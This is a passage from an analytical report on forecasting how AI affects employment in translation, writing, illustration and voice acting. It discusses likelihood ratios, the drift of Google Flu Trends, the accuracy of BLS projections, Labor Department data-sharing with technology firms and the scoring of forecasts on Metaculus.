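The ratios also depend on the outcome being forecast. Freelance writing posts fell steeply after 2022, while the estimated number of staff writers barely changed between 2024 and 2025. If platform losses are such weak evidence of staff job losses, the joint ratio for an OEWS count might be only 1.3, which would put the forecast at 25 percent, only slightly above the prior.

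### Estimating real ratios from past alarms

To replace the invented ratios, a researcher would need a list of past trades in which workers or experts raised an alarm, including the trades where nothing happened. Suppose the list has 40 trades. Fifteen of them lost a tenth of their staff within three years, and fast data had shown a fall beforehand in 12 of these. The other 25 did not lose staff, but fast data had shown a fall in 8 of them. The ratio is

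(12 ÷ 15) ÷ (8 ÷ 25) = 0.80 ÷ 0.32 = 2.5.

With so few cases, the 95 percent range for that ratio is about 1.3 to 4.7. If the prior is 20 percent, a forecast based on this signal alone could be anywhere from 25 to 54 percent.

False alarms are harder to find than correct warnings, because people remember occupations that disappeared. *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* (Handel, 2022) found little evidence of dramatic trends in occupations considered very vulnerable to AI and robots. Employment rose in many of the 11 occupations it compared between 2008 and 2018, according to *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*.

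However, these false alarms can't be used to set a ratio for testimony, because the people who raised them were mostly predicting what technology would be able to do. Translators who report losing a client are describing something that has already happened, which is usually better evidence. Handel's cases should make a forecaster skeptical of AI exposure scores, but they give much less reason to doubt invoices.

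### Google Flu Trends and the need for benchmarking

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting a doctor with flu-like symptoms, weeks before the official figures came out. Google's engineers searched 50 million terms for those that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms matched by accident. For example, searches about high school basketball followed the official figures closely because the basketball and flu seasons both fall in winter. The engineers removed terms like that, but the service still missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season.

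After Google revised the service, its estimates went from too low to too high. They were above the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011, and more than double it in early 2013. Changes to Google's search engine probably caused some of this error. In 2011 the search engine began suggesting extra searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. These features could increase searches for flu treatments even when flu cases had not risen.

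Freelance records can drift in the same way when a platform adds AI writing tools or changes its fees.

Benchmarking guards against drift by adjusting a fast but unrepresentative series to agree with a slower, representative one. In another invented example, contracts for writers on a platform fall 20 percent in a year. The official count of staff writers, published later, falls 5 percent, from 50,000 to 47,500, which is a quarter of the platform's percentage drop. The next year, contracts fall another 20 percent, so before the official count is out, the forecaster estimates that it will fall another 5 percent, to about 45,100.

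If the count is 46,600, her forecast will be off by about 1,500, while a forecast of no change would have been off by only 900. She should then cut the link from a quarter to about a tenth and trust the platform figures less.

Google Flu Trends failed this same test. Official figures three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu than Google's. Over the test period, the average error was 0.486 for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a projection from older official figures, and 0.232 for a model that used both and corrected itself as new official figures arrived. The searches were still useful, since adding them cut the projection's error by a quarter.

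The OEWS can serve as the slower series for staff translators and writers. A trade body would have to create one for freelance illustrators and voice actors, for instance by phoning a random sample of its members every year.

### How BLS makes its projections

Every year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes ten-year projections for about 830 occupations. It first projects the labor force and the whole economy, then each industry, and then the mix of occupations within each industry. The mix mostly follows past trends, and BLS changes it for a new technology only where it finds convincing evidence.

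Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain this rule with two earlier cases. In the early 2000s, photographic process workers, who develop and print film, had not yet lost jobs in the official data. But digital cameras were already replacing film, so BLS projected that employment in the occupation would fall 23.6 percent between 2004 and 2014. In the 2010s, BLS did not adjust its projections for truck drivers despite predictions about self-driving vehicles, because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay the technology. The number of heavy-truck drivers grew from about 1.7 million in 2012 to over 2.2 million in 2023.

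BLS was right about the direction both times, but the number of photographic process workers fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, nearly three times the projected fall. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) finds that, more widely, BLS often gets the direction right but has understated changes in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three.

For the 2023 to 2033 projections, BLS asked whether AI could do an occupation's main tasks and whether demand would make up for the time saved.

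| Occupation | Projected change, 2023 to 2033 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | Up 17.9 percent | Cheaper software raises demand, and companies need AI systems built |
| Lawyers | Up 5.2 percent | Someone has to check the AI's drafts, and clients want a person's advice |
| Paralegals | Up 1.2 percent | AI speeds up research and document review |
| Claims adjusters | Down 4.4 percent | AI estimates damage from photographs |
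| Customer service representatives | Down 5.0 percent | AI can already do their main tasks |

The bureau based these projections on what it knew in June 2024. A year later, it had lowered its projection for paralegals to 0.2 percent growth and for claims adjusters to a 5.1 percent fall, according to *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). Customer service employment fell almost as much in the year to May 2025 as it was projected to fall over ten years.

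Requiring convincing evidence means ignoring weak signals until they become strong. This rule protected BLS from a false alarm about truck drivers, but it also makes the bureau slow to recognize real changes, because the first signals are weak.

### How accurate have the projections been?

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, its projections for 2014 to 2024 correctly showed whether an occupational group would grow or shrink for 19 of 22 groups, or 86 percent. But only four groups shrank, so a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would have been right about 18, or 82 percent.

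The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also compares its projections with a naive model that assumes every occupation keeps its share of total employment. The BLS projections were more accurate for 475 of 820 occupations. For arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, the group that contains all four trades, the naive model was more accurate, with an error of 0.02 percentage points in the group's share of employment, compared with 0.06 for BLS. Over an earlier decade, 2008 to 2018, BLS correctly picked the occupations that would grow faster than the economy 52 percent of the time.

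The projections for translators can be checked against the 73,900 jobs that BLS estimates for 2025. The figures include the self-employed. Slator reported the oldest of these projections, in early 2018, and the 2023 one. BLS doesn't project the years between the start and end of each projection, so the fourth column assumes steady growth.

| Projection | Jobs in the first year | Projected jobs in the last year | Jobs expected by 2025 | Estimated jobs in 2025 |
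|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2026 | 68,200 | 80,300 | 79,100 | 73,900 |
| 2023 to 2033 | 78,300 | 80,100 | 78,700 | 73,900 |
| 2024 to 2034 | 75,300 | 76,600 | 75,400 | 73,900 |
| 2025 to 2035 | 73,900 | 75,400 | | |

In the oldest projection, BLS expected translator jobs to grow 18 percent in ten years, and after nine they had grown about 8 percent. The three later projections all show growth of about 2 percent, though each starts from a lower number of jobs than the one before. The *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* states that AI is reducing demand for interpreters and translators, but BLS evidently expects other demand, such as for sign language interpreters, to outweigh this.

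Heppner's finding suggests multiplying a projected change by two or three, but that can't correct a projection with the wrong sign. It would only turn 2 percent growth into 4 or 6 percent.

It is too early to call the 2023 projection wrong. Jobs could still reach the projected number if they grew by about 1 percent a year until 2033. Almost all of the fall since 2023 is among the self-employed, and the household survey BLS uses to count them is too small to measure that fall. Still, a forecaster who had listened to translators in 2023 would have predicted total jobs over the next two years better than the projection did, though not staff jobs.

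The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) are a reasonable starting point for estimating which occupations will grow faster than others, but they are not evidence on whether AI will reduce the total number of jobs. The August 2026 release shows total jobs rising from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, but BLS assumes that almost everyone who wants a job in 2035 will have one. If AI made every industry equally more productive, output would rise in the model and the number of jobs would stay the same. BLS also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace, and warns that otherwise its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

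### From one trade to the whole economy

The smallest step in scaling up is the most reliable. Even losing a third of the jobs in the four trades would directly affect only about 0.14 percent of workers, so any larger effect has to come from other occupations.

To estimate that, a forecaster needs three more numbers: the share of all jobs that consist of similar tasks, the fraction of that work that employers will hand to AI, and how much of the loss new demand will replace. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 percent of jobs are similar, AI takes a fifth of the work in them, and new demand replaces half of what is lost. The net loss is

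0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01,

or 1 percent of jobs, about 1.7 million.

Each figure could easily be half or double its true value. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the answer could be anywhere from an eighth of a percent to 8 percent. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the range narrows to roughly 0.3 to 3.3 percent. But they probably aren't independent, because a better model can do more kinds of work and more of each kind.

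Evidence from the four trades mainly helps estimate the second number, the fraction of work that clients hand over, and only for freelancers. It provides little information about how many other jobs are similar enough or how much new demand there will be. New demand can more than replace the lost work, as BLS expects it to for software developers.

Economists' estimates differ for the same reasons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth in total factor productivity, which is output that extra workers and capital can't explain. They range from about 0.07 percentage points, by Daron Acemoglu, to as much as 1.3 points, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both estimates start from the share of tasks that AI could do.

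Karger and colleagues also asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and the public for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. This let them separate disagreement about the technology from disagreement about its effects. Experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. In the rapid scenario, experts expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. That is nearly 14 times the number of people in the four trades, so most of the evidence for such a forecast has to come from elsewhere.

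### The Labor Department and the technology companies

In August 2026 Keith Sonderling, the acting US labor secretary, said that "the government does not have the data" on how AI is changing jobs, but that technology and other large companies do. He named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among the companies sharing data, and said the department had signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026). The data would supplement BLS surveys, whose response rates have dropped sharply. Sonderling said the department will publish the findings.

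The department had announced a related project in June, an AI workforce hub that will combine company data with work by BLS, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, said private data contain "leading indicators", according to CDO Magazine's *Labor Department to Launch AI Workforce Hub With New Economic Data Insights* (2026). The department will have to test that. Records of AI use may only be a faster way to measure changes already under way, or they may not measure jobs at all, since a marketing manager who drafts a brochure in ChatGPT may not have paid a writer before.

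The companies also have an interest in the answer, and Sonderling has said he expects more augmentation and new jobs, so the department would be more convincing if it published its methods before its results. Google Flu Trends suggests that each company should also tell the department when a product change affects the data, and supply old and new versions side by side for a while.

For the four trades, records of payments to people would be more useful than records of AI use. Amazon has some payment records because its subsidiary Audible runs a marketplace where authors hire narrators. Upwork and Fiverr, which Sonderling did not name to Axios, have far more.

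### Scoring forecasts

The Brier score is a simple way to score a forecast. It squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the count falls by a tenth | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 69 percent, treating the signals as independent | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 50 percent, allowing for overlap | 0.25 | 0.25 |
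| 20 percent, using the prior alone | 0.64 | 0.04 |

One result proves little, because a well-judged 69 percent forecast should still fail about three times in ten. Average accuracy over several dozen forecasts would show whether the early signals add anything to the prior. If forecasters who use testimony and platform data are no more accurate than those who use only official trends, they should stop using the testimony and platform data.

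The forecasting site Metaculus runs a public contest of this kind. The questions include employment by occupation, and Metaculus will score the answers against OEWS data. Metaculus reports that forecasters in the first round expected total US employment to fall by around 3 percent by 2035, and employment in the most exposed occupations by 17.2 percent. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* shows that they also expect the unemployment rate for new graduates to nearly double between 2025 and 2035.

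These numbers come from small groups, with a median of 27 forecasters per question, according to Metaculus. Anyone can take part, and five professional forecasters with strong records must also explain their reasoning. Metaculus acknowledges that their past accuracy is mostly on questions that resolve sooner than these.

Metaculus attributes much of the expected fall in employment to AI, partly because BLS projects growth of about 3 percent, which Metaculus treats as a forecast with little or no AI. But BLS has already lowered its projections for several occupations because of AI, and it reaches its total by assuming full employment. The gap between the two forecasts therefore mixes AI's effect with a difference in method. Metaculus has started a better test, which asks forecasters what would happen to employment if AI stopped improving.

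The contest settles its questions with the OEWS. Two of the six panels behind the May 2027 estimate date from November 2024 and May 2025, so a forecaster who correctly predicts a collapse in the spring of 2027 could still lose points. Metaculus also chose occupations that each employ a sizeable share of the workforce, which tends to exclude trades as small as illustration or voice acting. A contest on the number of contracts, the price per word and the number of paid studio hours would suit those trades better, but the companies that hold these records would have to agree to publish them on a fixed date.
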